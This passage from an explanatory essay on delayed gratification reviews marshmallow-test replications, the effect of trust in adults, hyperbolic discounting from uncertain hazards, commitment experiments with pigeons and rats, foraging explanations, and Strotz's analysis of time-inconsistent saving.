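Those larger groups come from *Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies From Preschool Delay of Gratification* (Shoda, Mischel and Peake, 1990). The researchers obtained later information from the parents of 185 of the 653 children who had taken part between 1968 and 1974. For 35 children who had waited with the rewards in view and without advice, they could compare waiting time with scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. Waiting time had a correlation of .42 with verbal scores and .57 with mathematical scores. Parents also rated children who had waited longer in this version as better at planning, concentrating and coping with frustration.

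In the other versions, the correlations with SAT scores were negative and not statistically significant. Shoda and colleagues had predicted that only the hard version would be informative. A child who can see the food and has no advice must find her own way to distract herself, and this skill may help her later at school. She needs the skill less when the food is out of sight or an adult has suggested what to think about.

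With 35 children, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the verbal correlation runs from .10 to .66. The correlation was .02 for the 17 boys and .74 for the 18 girls. Most of the children had parents who taught or studied at Stanford. Shoda and colleagues warned that the true association could be weaker, and that a stable home might have contributed to both the waiting and the later success.

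Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, examined this possibility with 918 children from a study that had followed families at ten US sites since the children's birth. They concentrated on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree, partly because the test lasted only seven minutes and 68% of the other children waited to the end. Among the 552, each extra minute of waiting at age four was associated with school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. This association was half as strong as the original one, and it shrank by two thirds after controls for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. HCPLive's *Replication of Marshmallow Test Reveals Delayed Gratification May Be Less Predictive* gives a coefficient of 0.28 before controls, which fell to 0.10 and then to 0.05 as the researchers added them. Links between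 waiting and behaviour at 15 were much weaker and seldom statistically significant.

Most of the difference in achievement was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who did not. This suggests that the test identifies children who grab the food almost at once, and that children who wait six minutes go on to achieve little more than those who wait two.

Some commentators thought news reports had made too much of the failure. Collins's *The marshmallow test held up OK* notes that the replication used a shorter test, other measures of achievement and a different population, any of which could explain the weaker correlation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Marshmallow Test Fail to Replicate?* points out that the result for achievement at 15 remained statistically significant after the first set of controls, which included income and home environment. It disappeared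 only when the researchers also controlled for the child's abilities and behaviour at four.

How to interpret that last step depends on what makes children patient. If a good home makes them both patient and successful, the controls remove a misleading link between the two. But if children use general cognitive skills to wait, controlling for those skills removes part of what the test measures. The regression cannot distinguish these cases. It is more useful for judging whether training children to wait would improve their later lives. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, Watts said that such training would probably have very small effects unless it also changed broader abilities.

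The evidence from adults is no stronger. In the same national sample, 702 people answered questions about their work, health and behaviour at age 26. Those who had waited longer at four tended to have slightly more education (a correlation of .17) and a slightly lower body mass index (−.17), but almost no association was statistically significant after controls. For the original Stanford children, *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* found no detectable link between the nursery-school wait and economic outcomes in mid-life, although this group was again small and unusually wealthy. Another analysis of the national sample's adolescent data, with other outcomes and controls, did find links, the strongest with problem behaviour at 15.

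### Whether the adult will keep the promise

A child may also stop waiting because she doubts that the second marshmallow will come. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational Snacking*, gave 28 children, aged from three and a half to nearly six, a reason to trust or distrust the adult before the test began. Each child started an art project with poor materials, and the adult promised to fetch better ones if the child waited. She brought them to 14 of the children, but returned to the other 14 empty-handed and apologised. She did this twice, first with crayons and then with stickers, before offering the marshmallows.

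The 14 children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds for the 14 with the unreliable adult. Nine children in the reliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, but only one in the unreliable group did. Because the children were randomly assigned to an adult, a difference in willpower between the groups is unlikely to explain these results.

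Disappointment might still be one explanation, since sad thoughts had shortened the wait at Stanford and these children had just missed out on crayons and stickers. In a later experiment, *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (2018), children waited an average of 734 seconds in the baseline condition, 535 seconds after an adult had broken commitments with bad results, and 394 seconds after an adult had broken commitments with good results. If disappointment were the main cause, broken commitments with good results should have shortened the wait less than those with bad results. They shortened it more, so the children seem to have responded to the broken commitments themselves.

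Suppose a child dislikes a 15-minute wait as much as losing half a marshmallow. She can eat the first marshmallow whatever happens, and waiting gives her a chance p of getting a second, so she should wait only if p is above one half. If the adult might also take the first marshmallow away, p must be higher still. Two children with the same tastes and self-control can therefore make different choices because they have met different adults. In the national sample, 23% of children whose mothers had no degree gave up within 20 seconds, compared with 10% of the others. Experience of broken promises may account for part of that gap, but researchers cannot tell from waiting times alone.

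### A rule for when to stop

In Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, the starting point is a rule for any reward that grows while an agent waits. Its present value is

V(τ) = R(τ)G(τ)

where R(τ) is the size of the reward at time τ and G(τ) is the discount function. V rises as long as R grows by a larger percentage per unit of time than G falls. The agent should therefore wait while the reward grows faster than she discounts it, and take it when the two rates are equal.

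Suppose a reward grows in proportion to time, so that it is 10 units at time 10 and 20 units at time 20. Its growth rate at time τ is 1/τ, so an agent who discounts at 5% per unit of time should stop waiting when 1/τ = 0.05, which is at time 20. Valued from the start, the reward is worth 6.1 if she takes it at time 10, 7.4 at time 20 and 6.7 at time 30. She stops at time 20 because each period adds only one unit, which is a shrinking percentage of what she already has. She has not become less patient, since her discount rate is 5% throughout. In *Self-control*, Suter, Radford and Houston reach a similar conclusion about animals, whose net energy intake falls if they wait beyond a critical delay for a larger portion.

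The second marshmallow arrives all at once rather than growing gradually. For a child who discounts at 5% a minute, two marshmallows after T minutes are worth 2e^(−0.05T), which is more than one marshmallow now if T is below about 14. If she knew that the adult would be away for ten minutes, she should wait, and her reason to wait would get stronger every minute because less of the delay would be left. If she knew that the adult would be away for 15 minutes, she should eat at once. She should not wait for six minutes and then ring the bell in either case.

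Stopping midway can be the right choice for the Stanford children because they did not know how long the adult would be away. McGuire and Kable (2013), in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, argue that the best plan depends on what the time already waited indicates about the time left. Each minute spent waiting for a film to end brings the end a minute closer, but a long silence after sending an email suggests that the reply will take longer still, or may never come.

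For example, suppose a child thinks there is an 80% chance that the adult has gone on a short errand and will return at some moment in the next five minutes, each moment being equally likely. Otherwise he has gone for half an hour. The second marshmallow is worth 1 to her, and each minute of waiting costs her 0.1. She can compare three plans:

- If she rings at once, she gains nothing and pays nothing.
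- If she waits however long it takes, she is sure of the marshmallow, but her expected wait is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 minutes, so she gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
- If she waits five minutes and then rings, she has a 0.8 chance of the marshmallow and an expected wait of 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 minutes, so she gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The third plan is the best, and no other stopping time improves on it. After five minutes without the adult, she knows that 25 more remain, so she would lose 2.5 by waiting and gain a marshmallow worth 1. When she stops, she is carrying out her original plan, and neither her tastes nor her discount rate has changed, though to someone watching she seems to have chosen the larger reward and then lost her nerve.

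McGuire and Kable asked people to predict how much longer various delays would last. In several everyday settings, the longer people had already waited, the longer they expected the remaining wait to be. In an earlier experiment (2012), adults learned from experience how long rewards took to arrive, and they persisted longer where the timing made waiting worthwhile. This supports the idea that people adjust to the delays they experience, but it does not show what a four-year-old in an unfamiliar room believes about the adult's return.

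Beliefs about the delay also cannot explain why hiding the food or thinking of something else made such a difference, because children were randomly assigned their instructions, none of which concerned when the adult would return. But attention could change how unpleasant it is to wait. If seeing the food raises the unpleasantness in the example from 0.1 to 0.3 a minute, the five-minute plan yields 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the child should ring at once. A pleasant thought that lowers it again makes waiting worthwhile. On this reading, the Stanford experiments changed how unpleasant the wait was, while Kidd and colleagues changed how likely the reward was to come, and a child could respond sensibly to both.

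The model does not show that children make such calculations, and it does not rule out a failure of self-control. The bell records only when a child stopped waiting, and she may have rung it because frustration overwhelmed her rather than because sheweighed the choice.

### Unknown hazards and the hyperbolic curve

A hazard is the chance per unit of time of losing a delayed reward. An agent who faces a known, constant hazard will discount exponentially, as in the first section's example of a steady 10% risk. In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), Sozou showed that an agent who does not know the size of a constant hazard can discount hyperbolically.

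If the hazard is λ, the reward survives a delay D with probability e^(−λD). Suppose the agent thinks small hazards more likely than large ones, and gives each possible λ the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has an average of k. To find the weight of the delayed reward, she averages its chance of surviving over all the hazards she thinks possible:

w(D) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λD) (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) ÷ (D + 1/k) = 1/(1+kD)

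This is exactly the hyperbolic function, although the agent has no time preference and every hazard she considers is constant.

A simpler case shows why the rate falls. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 40% a month or zero. The reward's chance of surviving is 80% after one month, 68% after two and 61% after three. If the reward has lasted until the start of a given month, its risk of disappearing during that month is therefore 20% in the first, 15% in the second and about 11% in the third. High-risk rewards tend to disappear early, so one that lasts several months is probably safe and faces little risk in the next month.

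Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general form, in which the agent can be more or less sure of the hazard. The weight is (1 + kD/n)^(−n), where k is again the average hazard and a larger n means less uncertainty. With n = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola. As n increases, the curve approaches the exponential that an agent who knew the hazard would use.

Uncertainty of this kind explains the shape of the curve better than it explains preference reversals. The woman in the first section, who discounted with k = 0.2 a month, preferred the December trip in January and the November trip when November came. Suppose she discounted because of an unknown hazard, and would have heard if either booking had fallen through. By November the December trip has survived ten months, so she should now think the hazard is probably low. The chance that it survives one more month is 3/3.2, or about 94%, which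 makes it worth 115 × 0.94 = 108, so she should keep to her plan. She reverses only if she ignores this evidence, or if something new makes the last month as uncertain as the first month looked in January.

### Are the hazards large enough?

A common objection is that real hazards are too small to produce the impatience researchers measure. Death is the easiest hazard to measure, and Tannira and Bettencourt acknowledge that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals. Even at 65, the risk of dying is only about 1% to 1.6% a year, according to life tables.

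Over short delays the mismatch is worse. A hazard alone would have to be at least 4.6% a minute to make two marshmallows in 15 minutes worth less than one now. At that rate, a child would expect to lose about 94% of all promised treats within an hour. She may distrust a particular adult, but hardly any child can believe that delayed rewards in general are so risky.

Tannira and Bettencourt reply that mortality is only one of several things that make waiting unattractive. Some of the others do not shorten the odds of getting the reward but slow its growth, and the two have the same effect on choice. If an asset grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, its growth rate for a risk-averse agent is

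g − ησ²/2

where η measures how strongly she dislikes risk. With average growth of 8%, volatility of 20% and η = 1, the adjusted rate is 6%, and an agent who does not discount at all will wait. But dislike of risk increases steeply near the minimum that someone needs to live on. If her income is only 10% above that minimum, their formula multiplies η by 11, and the adjusted growth rate is then about −14%. She should take the money now, and an economist who observed only her choice would conclude that she discounts the future heavily.

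The same reasoning can make people look patient. In a simple model of retirement, Tannira and Bettencourt gave everyone the same mortality but let the wages of better-educated workers peak later and higher. These workers retired later and so appeared more patient, although everyone in the model had the same attitude to time. But the model produced realistic retirement ages only with lower mortality than life tables report.

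Their reply shows that hazards need not be the whole explanation, but not how much the other causes contribute. The calculation for the poor saver uses possible values, and Tannira and Bettencourt propose measuring the real ones with experiments that vary the growth of a reward separately from the risk of losing it. The reply does not extend easily to the nursery school, where the prize was fixed and the children were not short of food. Broken promises, an unknown delay and the frustration of looking at the marshmallow are more plausible causes there. Tannira and Bettencourt also did not derive present bias.

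## Pigeons that block their own later choice

A pigeon in a laboratory has less reason than a nursery-school child to doubt that a later reward will come. By the time experimenters measure its preferences, it has experienced the same delays many times, and the food has come on schedule. Uncertainty about hazards can make discounting hyperbolic, but it should have little effect here. Yet pigeons often choose the smaller, sooner reward, even though they lose a lot of food by doing so. Some will also peck a key beforehand that prevents them from choosing it.

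### Choosing before the temptation arrives

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, gave pigeons a choice between two seconds' access to grain immediately and four seconds' access after a four-second delay. The birds always took the smaller, immediate reward. The researchers then added an earlier choice. After a wait of T seconds, one option offered the same two rewards and the other offered only the larger, delayed one. When T was short, the birds chose the option with both rewards and then took the smaller one, but when T was long, they chose the option with only the larger reward.

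Economists call this commitment, which means removing or penalising a later option in advance. An agent whose preferences stay the same gains nothing from it, because she would pick the larger reward anyway. But the pigeons need not have foreseen that they would give in. Whenever they kept both rewards available, the trial ended in a small meal, so they may have learned which meal followed each early option and preferred the larger one when both were far off.

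George Ainslie published a stricter test in 1974. If his pigeons pecked a key, they got a small meal at once, and if they left it alone, they got a larger one a little later. Most of the birds pecked it on almost every trial. Ainslie also lit a key of another colour earlier in the trial. According to his *Annotated Bibliography*, pecking this early key did nothing except prevent the bird from pecking the tempting key later. Three of the ten birds pecked the early key consistently, but not when the tempting key would still be available afterwards. The other seven did not learn to use it, so the experiment shows only that some pigeons can commit themselves.

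Commitment can also work by penalty. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose in advance to be punished for taking the smaller reward, and they did so more often when the rewards were further off. Occasionally a bird made this choice, then took the smaller reward anyway and was punished.

Rats behave similarly when the outcomes are painful. Mazur's textbook chapter *Choice* describes an experiment in which they tended to choose a large delayed shock over a smaller one that came sooner. When they could commit themselves to the smaller shock a few seconds before the trial began, they frequently did.

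### Moving both rewards further away

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) looked directly for the change of preference. Six pigeons chose between a green key, which gave two seconds of food after D seconds, and a white key, which gave four seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. Each trial lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird pecked, so taking the smaller reward did not make the next trial start sooner.

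Over 11 months and 320 sessions, the researchers varied D between a hundredth of a second and 12 seconds. All six birds preferred the smaller reward when it was almost immediate, and all six switched to the larger one at some delay between a hundredth of a second and eight seconds. When D returned to a hundredth of a second, four birds went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. Long practice with delays may have changed those two. *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts* (Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie, 2024) cites earlier studies in which greater exposure to delays increased the choice of larger-later rewards.

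### How Mazur measured the curve

These experiments show that preferences switch, but they give little information about how fast value falls with delay. The psychologist James Mazur measured this in the 1980s with an adjusting-delay method. One key gives a small reward after a fixed delay, and the other gives a larger reward after a delay that changes. The experimenter lengthens the larger reward's delay if the bird keeps choosing it, and shortens that delay if the bird keeps choosing the smaller reward. When the bird chooses each about equally often, the two rewards are worth the same to it.

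*Developmental telomere attrition predicts impulsive decision-making in adult starlings* used a version of the method in which birds chose between one pellet after one second and five pellets after an adjustable delay. In each block of four trials, two offered only one option, so that the bird experienced the current delays, and the other two let it choose freely.

Mazur's equation multiplies the amount of a reward, A, by the hyperbolic weight for its delay D:

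V = A/(1 + kD)

If a bird is indifferent between A₁ after D₁ and A₂ after D₂, the equation implies

D₂ = (A₂/A₁)D₁ + (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k

Suppose the second reward is twice as large and k is 1 per second, so that D₂ = 2D₁ + 1. The bird will wait up to one second for the larger reward when the smaller one is immediate, and up to 11 seconds when the smaller one is five seconds away. An exponential discounter that also waits up to one second in the first case would wait only six in the second, because the difference between the two delays stays constant. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* explains how to distinguish the two discount curves by plotting D₂ against D₁. The line has a slope of 1 under exponential discounting and a slope equal to the ratio of the larger amount to the smaller under hyperbolic discounting.

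Mazur's pigeons produced slopes above 1, and Gomes-Ng and colleagues judge that his equation describes choices between two such options relatively well. Pigeons also put off work in a similar way. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* reports another of Mazur's experiments, in which pigeons chose to make as many as 30 pecks after 20 seconds rather than five pecks after six seconds.

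But the equation does not fit every experiment if A is just the seconds of feeding. Mazur's chapter describes a study in which pigeons chose between two seconds of grain after a two-second delay and six seconds of grain after a six-second delay. They took the smaller meal on nearly every trial and lost about two thirds of the grain they could have had. When the experimenters added 18 seconds to both delays, the birds chose the larger meal more than 80% of the time. The theory predicts this reversal but not the choice at short delays, because 6/(1 + 6k) exceeds 2/(1 + 2k) for every value of k. The equation can fit these birds only if six seconds of feeding is worth less than three times as much as two seconds, which is plausible if the first mouthfuls matter most.

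The value of k that describes a bird also varies with conditions. In an experiment modelled on the marshmallow test, pigeons waited 15 seconds for their preferred grain on about 80% of trials when the food was out of sight, but on only about 15% when they could see it, even though the food and the delay were the same.

### The moment of reversal

Take k = 1 and suppose a pigeon can have 6 units of food, or 10 units one unit of time later.

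| Time until the smaller reward | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Far from the choice, the larger reward is worth more to the bird. The two are equal when the smaller reward is half a unit away, and after that the smaller one is worth more. Two units beforehand, the bird should commit itself if it can, because the larger reward is worth 2.5 and the smaller one 2. A quarter of a unit beforehand, it already prefers the smaller reward and should keep that option available. Rachlin and Green found this pattern when they varied T. An exponential discounter's ranking stays the same as rewards draw near, so it would have no use for a commitment key.

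### Rules as bargains with later selves

A pigeon can commit itself only if somebody has installed the key. Ainslie lists four ways people commit themselves: using physical devices or other people's opinion, turning their attention away from the temptation, controlling an emotion before it grows, and adopting a personal rule such as "no drinking on weekdays". Only the last needs explaining, since nothing seems to stop a person from breaking her own rule.

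Ainslie argues that a person trying to stay sober sees each choice as a precedent. If she drinks tonight, she will expect to drink on later nights too, and so will have less hope of getting the benefits of staying sober. He calls this a private side bet, in which she stakes her confidence in her future self-control. He compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but loses if cheating ends the cooperation. Here the players are the same person at successive times, and each wants to make an exception for herself while the others stay sober.

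The worked example shows how a rule can change the preference. Suppose the choice between 6 now and 10 one unit later comes up every five units of time, five times in all. A person who decides all five together, at the moment when the first smaller reward is available, compares these totals:

- five smaller rewards: 6 + 6/6 + 6/11 + 6/16 + 6/21 ≈ 8.2
- five larger rewards: 10/2 + 10/7 + 10/12 + 10/17 + 10/22 ≈ 8.3

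She now prefers the larger rewards, although she would choose the smaller one if she considered only today. The smaller reward's advantage comes from being immediate, and only the first of the five is immediate. With four choices in the series, she would still slightly prefer the smaller rewards. Grouping the choices would make no difference to an exponential discounter, because both values in each later pair shrink in the same proportion, so the preferred option stays the same.

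However, she would do better still by taking 6 today and the larger reward on every later occasion, which is worth about 9.3. So the rule holds only if she believes that an exception today will lead to more. Waiting today is worth 1 unit less to her than taking the 6, and keeping the rule on the other four occasions is worth about 1.1 more than breaking it on all four. She therefore has reason to wait only if giving in today would lower her chance of keeping the rule afterwards by more than about 91 percentage points. With ten choices instead of five, a drop of about 61 points would be enough.

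That condition is demanding, and one drink may not influence later ones that much. As an advocate of resolute choice would say, she may also be able to keep her plan simply because she adopted it, without predicting what an exception would lead to.

### Does grouping choices increase patience?

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested how bundling rewards affects choice in eight rats. One lever gave between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar solution immediately, and the other gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions, each press produced a single reward. In others, it produced the chosen reward three times, six seconds apart, with no chance to switch. Over 72 sessions, the rats chose the delayed reward significantly more often when one press determined three rewards. The difference appeared when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres.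 With smaller or larger amounts, the rats strongly preferred one lever in both conditions.

If k is one third per second, for example, a rat choosing one reward should be indifferent between the delayed 150 microlitres and an immediate 75 microlitres. When it chooses three, the immediate amount has to rise to about 90 microlitres for the rat to remain indifferent, whereas exponential discounting predicts that the amount stays the same.

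Shull, Mellon and Sharp, in *Delay and number of food reinforcers*, also found signs that animals add up discounted rewards. Their pigeons chose between two periods of equal length, one with two food deliveries and one with five. The birds tended to favour the period with the higher total value, counting sooner deliveries for more. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite an experiment in which grouping made people more patient too.

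These results support the adding-up that Ainslie's theory needs, but they are weak evidence for the bargaining. The rats could not take the small reward first and the large ones later, because their choice of lever fixed all three rewards. A person with a rule can always make an exception, and the theory has to explain why she doesn't. Ainslie acknowledges that this part is hard to test in a controlled experiment, because a person's current choice depends on what she predicts she will choose later, and that prediction depends on her current choice. He relies partly on how well the theory matches older descriptions of willpower, and on experiments that imitate the situation by having different people bargain with each other.

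Personal rules also have drawbacks. When a choice counts as a precedent, a person may stop judging it on its merits. A dieter may refuse a slice of cake at her daughter's wedding because of what it would imply about next month. Ainslie argues that people can become imprisoned by their own rules and may even experience them as an outside force. In his survey of college students and jail inmates, those who found personal rules useful tended to have more compulsive traits and to use external devices less. The correlation does not show which came first.

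A lapse also weakens the rule, because the rule depends on her confidence that she will keep it. Suppose that after one lapse she thinks she has only a 50% chance of keeping the rule even if she waits today. Another exception can then lower that chance by at most 50 percentage points, too little to make waiting worthwhile in either the five-choice or the ten-choice example.

### Impatience as good foraging

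Ainslie takes hyperbolic discounting as a basic fact about animals and explains self-control as a way around it. Foraging researchers doubt that premise. An animal that feeds all day should maximise its reward rate, the food it gets per unit of time, and a smaller meal that comes sooner sometimes gives the higher rate.

Suppose the choice between 6 now and 10 one unit later keeps recurring, and the animal must wait s units after each meal before it can choose again. The smaller meal yields 6/s per unit of time and the larger one 10/(s + 1). If s is 1, the rates are 6 and 5, so the animal should take the smaller meal. If s is 4, they are 1.5 and 2, so it should wait for the larger one.

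With s = 1, these rates are the same as the hyperbolic values for k = 1. In general, a reward A after a delay D gives the same rate as an immediate reward of A/(1 + D/s), if the animal gets nothing else in the meantime. This is Mazur's equation with k = 1/s. An animal with no time preference can therefore appear to discount hyperbolically. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general result, in which food available elsewhere adds a further loss that rises linearly with the delay.

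This means impatience is sometimes correct. Gomes-Ng and colleagues offered pigeons two helpings of grain after a variable delay or four after 60 seconds, with a fixed 40-second interval before every choice. When the delay for the smaller reward was five seconds, choosing it earned more grain per minute, and the birds almost always did. But most of them still preferred it when the delay was 30 seconds, even though waiting for four helpings would have earned more.

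In many other experiments, including Ainslie and Herrnstein's, all trials last equally long, so the larger reward always gives the higher rate. Yet animals seem to ignore the time after a reward when they choose, and *Rationalizing Decision-Making* treats this as the main difficulty for reward-rate theories. One reply is that they fail to learn how long that time is. Sutlief and colleagues similarly attribute the remaining mistakes to animals giving too little weight to time spent outside the option they are considering. On this view, a pigeon that takes the smaller reward has the right goal, maximizing its reward rate, but misjudges the time involved.

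### Monkeys at two tasks

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, compared how four rhesus monkeys chose in both a standard choice task and a foraging task. In the standard task, the monkeys chose between a smaller amount of fluid sooner and a larger amount later, with delays of up to six seconds. A shrinking bar showed the time left before the reward, but the screen was blank during the extra time added to make all trials equally long. The monkeys' discount rates (k) ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a reward lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

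The foraging task imitated feeding in a patch that gradually runs out. Staying gave a reward after 0.6 seconds. This reward started at 333 microlitres and fell by about 22 each time. Leaving gave nothing and took 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, but reset the reward to its maximum. The best rule is to leave when the reward rate from staying falls to the rate the animal can get overall. If leaving takes eight seconds, trials are one second apart and reaction times are ignored, that means leaving after about nine rewards. A monkey that discounts steeply should stay longer, because leaving postpones its next drink.

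All four monkeys left far earlier than their own discount rates predicted. The foraging rule predicted their behaviour better, even though Blanchard and Hayden had not fitted it to the data. Once the researchers set aside extreme cases, three of the four monkeys stayed somewhat longer than was optimal, as an impatient animal would. But on days when a monkey was more impatient than usual in the standard task, it did not reliably stay longer in the patch. If k measured a general attitude to time, the two should have varied together. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) likewise reports two experiments in which people's choices were closer to optimal when the options resembled foraging.

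Animals that look patient in a patch may instead be biased towards staying. Gomes-Ng and colleagues gave their six pigeons two kinds of patch and found this bias in both. When staying led to the larger-later reward, nearly all the birds looked patient, and when staying led to the smaller-sooner one, they looked impatient. They still preferred to stay for the smaller reward when both rewards took 60 seconds. Blue jays in an earlier study did not show this bias, so the result may not hold for other species. It does not directly undermine the monkey results, since patience there meant leaving.

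In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) challenge Blanchard and Hayden more directly. Their eight rats followed the broad foraging rules but stayed in patches too long. The researchers then moved three seconds of waiting from after each reward to before it, leaving the total time unchanged. This should not change when a reward-rate maximiser leaves a patch, but the rats left earlier. A second group of eight rats left earlier when the time after each reward grew longer, so rats were not ignoring that time. A quasi-hyperbolic discount curve best fitted behaviour in both the foraging and intertemporal choice tasks. Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons failed partly because researchers tried only simpler discount curves.

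The commitment experiments are also hard to explain as correct foraging. An animal that maximised its true reward rate would count the whole cycle of waiting, eating and waiting again. It would rank the two meals the same way before the delay and at the moment of choice, so it would gain nothing by removing one of them. An animal that counts only the time left before a meal, plus a fixed allowance for what follows, values meals according to Mazur's equation. Its ranking changes as the meals get closer, so it can benefit from using the early key to remove one of them.

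## A saver who keeps revising the plan

A person living on her savings decides every year how much to spend, and she can choose any amount, whereas a pigeon with an early key chooses between two meals and has only one moment of temptation to avoid. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether the saver will carry out her original plan if her tastes and means turn out exactly as she expected.

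### The best plan today

Strotz's saver has a fixed stock K to consume between date 0 and date T. She earns no interest, has no other income and faces no risk. At date τ, she values a plan as

U_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u(c(t), t) dt

where c(t) is what she consumes at date t, u is the enjoyment she gets from it, and λ is her discount function, with λ(0) = 1. The weight λ depends only on how far away a date is. If she looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, that belongs in u, and it stays the same as the day gets nearer. Only the weight for distance changes.

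The saver's best plan spreads the stock so that one more unit would add the same discounted enjoyment at every date. If a unit would add more in year three than in year five, she would move one from year five to year three.

Suppose a saver has 100 units to last three years. She gives full weight to the current year and half weight to each later year, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. If her enjoyment is the logarithm of what she consumes, her best plan is to divide the units in proportion to these weights, consuming 50, 25 and 25. She consumes 50 in the first year as planned. In the second year, that year has full weight and the third still has half, so she divides the remaining 50 into 33.3 and 16.7. This leaves her a third less for the final year than the 25 she planned, although nothing unexpected has happened.

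If the saver reconsiders continuously, she follows each plan only for an instant. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2006) derives the resulting path and cites an earlier observation that, in retrospect, such behaviour makes no sense from any point of view. The saver in the example would never have chosen 50, 33.3 and 16.7 as a plan for all three years.

### Why the discount function must be k^t

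Strotz proved that she will confirm her plans only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. The argument is easiest to see one year at a time. At date 0, she divides money between years one and two using the weights λ(1) and λ(2). When year one arrives, the weights on the same two years are λ(0), which is 1, and λ(1). She will divide the money as planned only if the ratio has stayed the same:

λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/1, so λ(2) = λ(1)²

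Comparing years two and three from date 0 and then from date 1 gives λ(3)/λ(2) = λ(2)/λ(1), so λ(3) = λ(1)³. Repeating this step for every later year gives a weight of k^t at distance t, where k = λ(1). In the example, a weight of ½ on next year would require a weight of ¼ on the year after, but the saver also gives that year a weight of ½.

Strotz's own proof treats time as continuous. Let m(t) be the marginal utility at date t, the extra enjoyment from consuming slightly more then.

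1. The best plan at date 0 makes λ(t)m(t) the same at every date.
2. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives λ′(t)/λ(t) = −m′(t)/m(t).
3. At a later date τ, the best plan for the remaining time satisfies λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) = −m′(t)/m(t).
4. If she keeps to the first plan, m(t) is the same in both equations, so λ′(t)/λ(t) = λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) for every t and τ.
5. The proportional rate at which λ falls is therefore the same at every distance. Strotz writes this constant as ln k, and since λ(0) = 1, λ(t) = k^t.

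Conversely, a saver who discounts by k^t, the exponential discount function, keeps to her plans, as the two trips in the first section showed. Strotz called this the harmony case, but he saw no reason why the tendency Pigou described, to undervalue future pleasures, should take exactly this form.

The theorem assumes that weights depend only on how far off a date is. Tyson gives the condition for plans to hold when weights may also depend on the date itself. If δ(s, t) is the weight that the saver at date t puts on date s, her plans hold exactly when δ(s, t) = σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ. A saver who discounts only for the risk of dying, and knows that risk at every age, meets this condition. If σ(s) is her chance at birth of living to age s, then σ(s)/σ(t) is her chance of reaching s once she has reached t. Her discount rate rises as she ages, but she never revises her plan.

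### Two ways to deal with a later self

Strotz described two options for a saver who notices that she keeps revising her plans. One is to precommit, as three of Ainslie's pigeons did. Strotz's examples included insurance policies and Christmas clubs, which are accounts that hold small regular deposits until December and often paid poor interest. He had his own university spread his nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He thought that even a worker who took on a new debt as soon as he had paid off the last might be committing himself, since his creditors would make him pay.

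Strotz was puzzled that people do not commit themselves more often. He thought the main reason was uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes it valuable to keep options open. Suppose that by locking up her savings, the saver would gain 4 units from avoiding overspending if she had no emergency, but lose 50 if she had one. With a one-in-ten chance of an emergency, she should leave the money accessible, because the expected gain from locking it up, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, is less than the expected loss, 0.1 × 50 = 5.

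Commitment may also be hard to enforce. A saver can promise to pay a friend if she fails to save, but the promise is of little use if the two can agree to cancel it. Laibson adds in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) that American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty larger than the other party's loss, and the friend loses nothing when the saver overspends.

The other strategy is consistent planning, in which she rejects any plan she knows she will abandon and picks the best of the rest. Strotz concluded that she should act as if she discounted at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which her true discount function falls at the present moment. Tyson reports that economists, beginning with Robert Pollak in 1968, soon found this solution defective. In Strotz's calculation, each self can only rearrange consumption within a brief interval whose total is already fixed, but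 a real saver can also spend what she had meant for later.

Economists now usually solve the problem backwards, working out what the last self will do with whatever she inherits, then what the self before her will do knowing this, and so on to the present. Pollak called an agent who reasons like this sophisticated, because she foresees that she will depart from her plans. A naive agent expects to carry out whatever plan looks best today.

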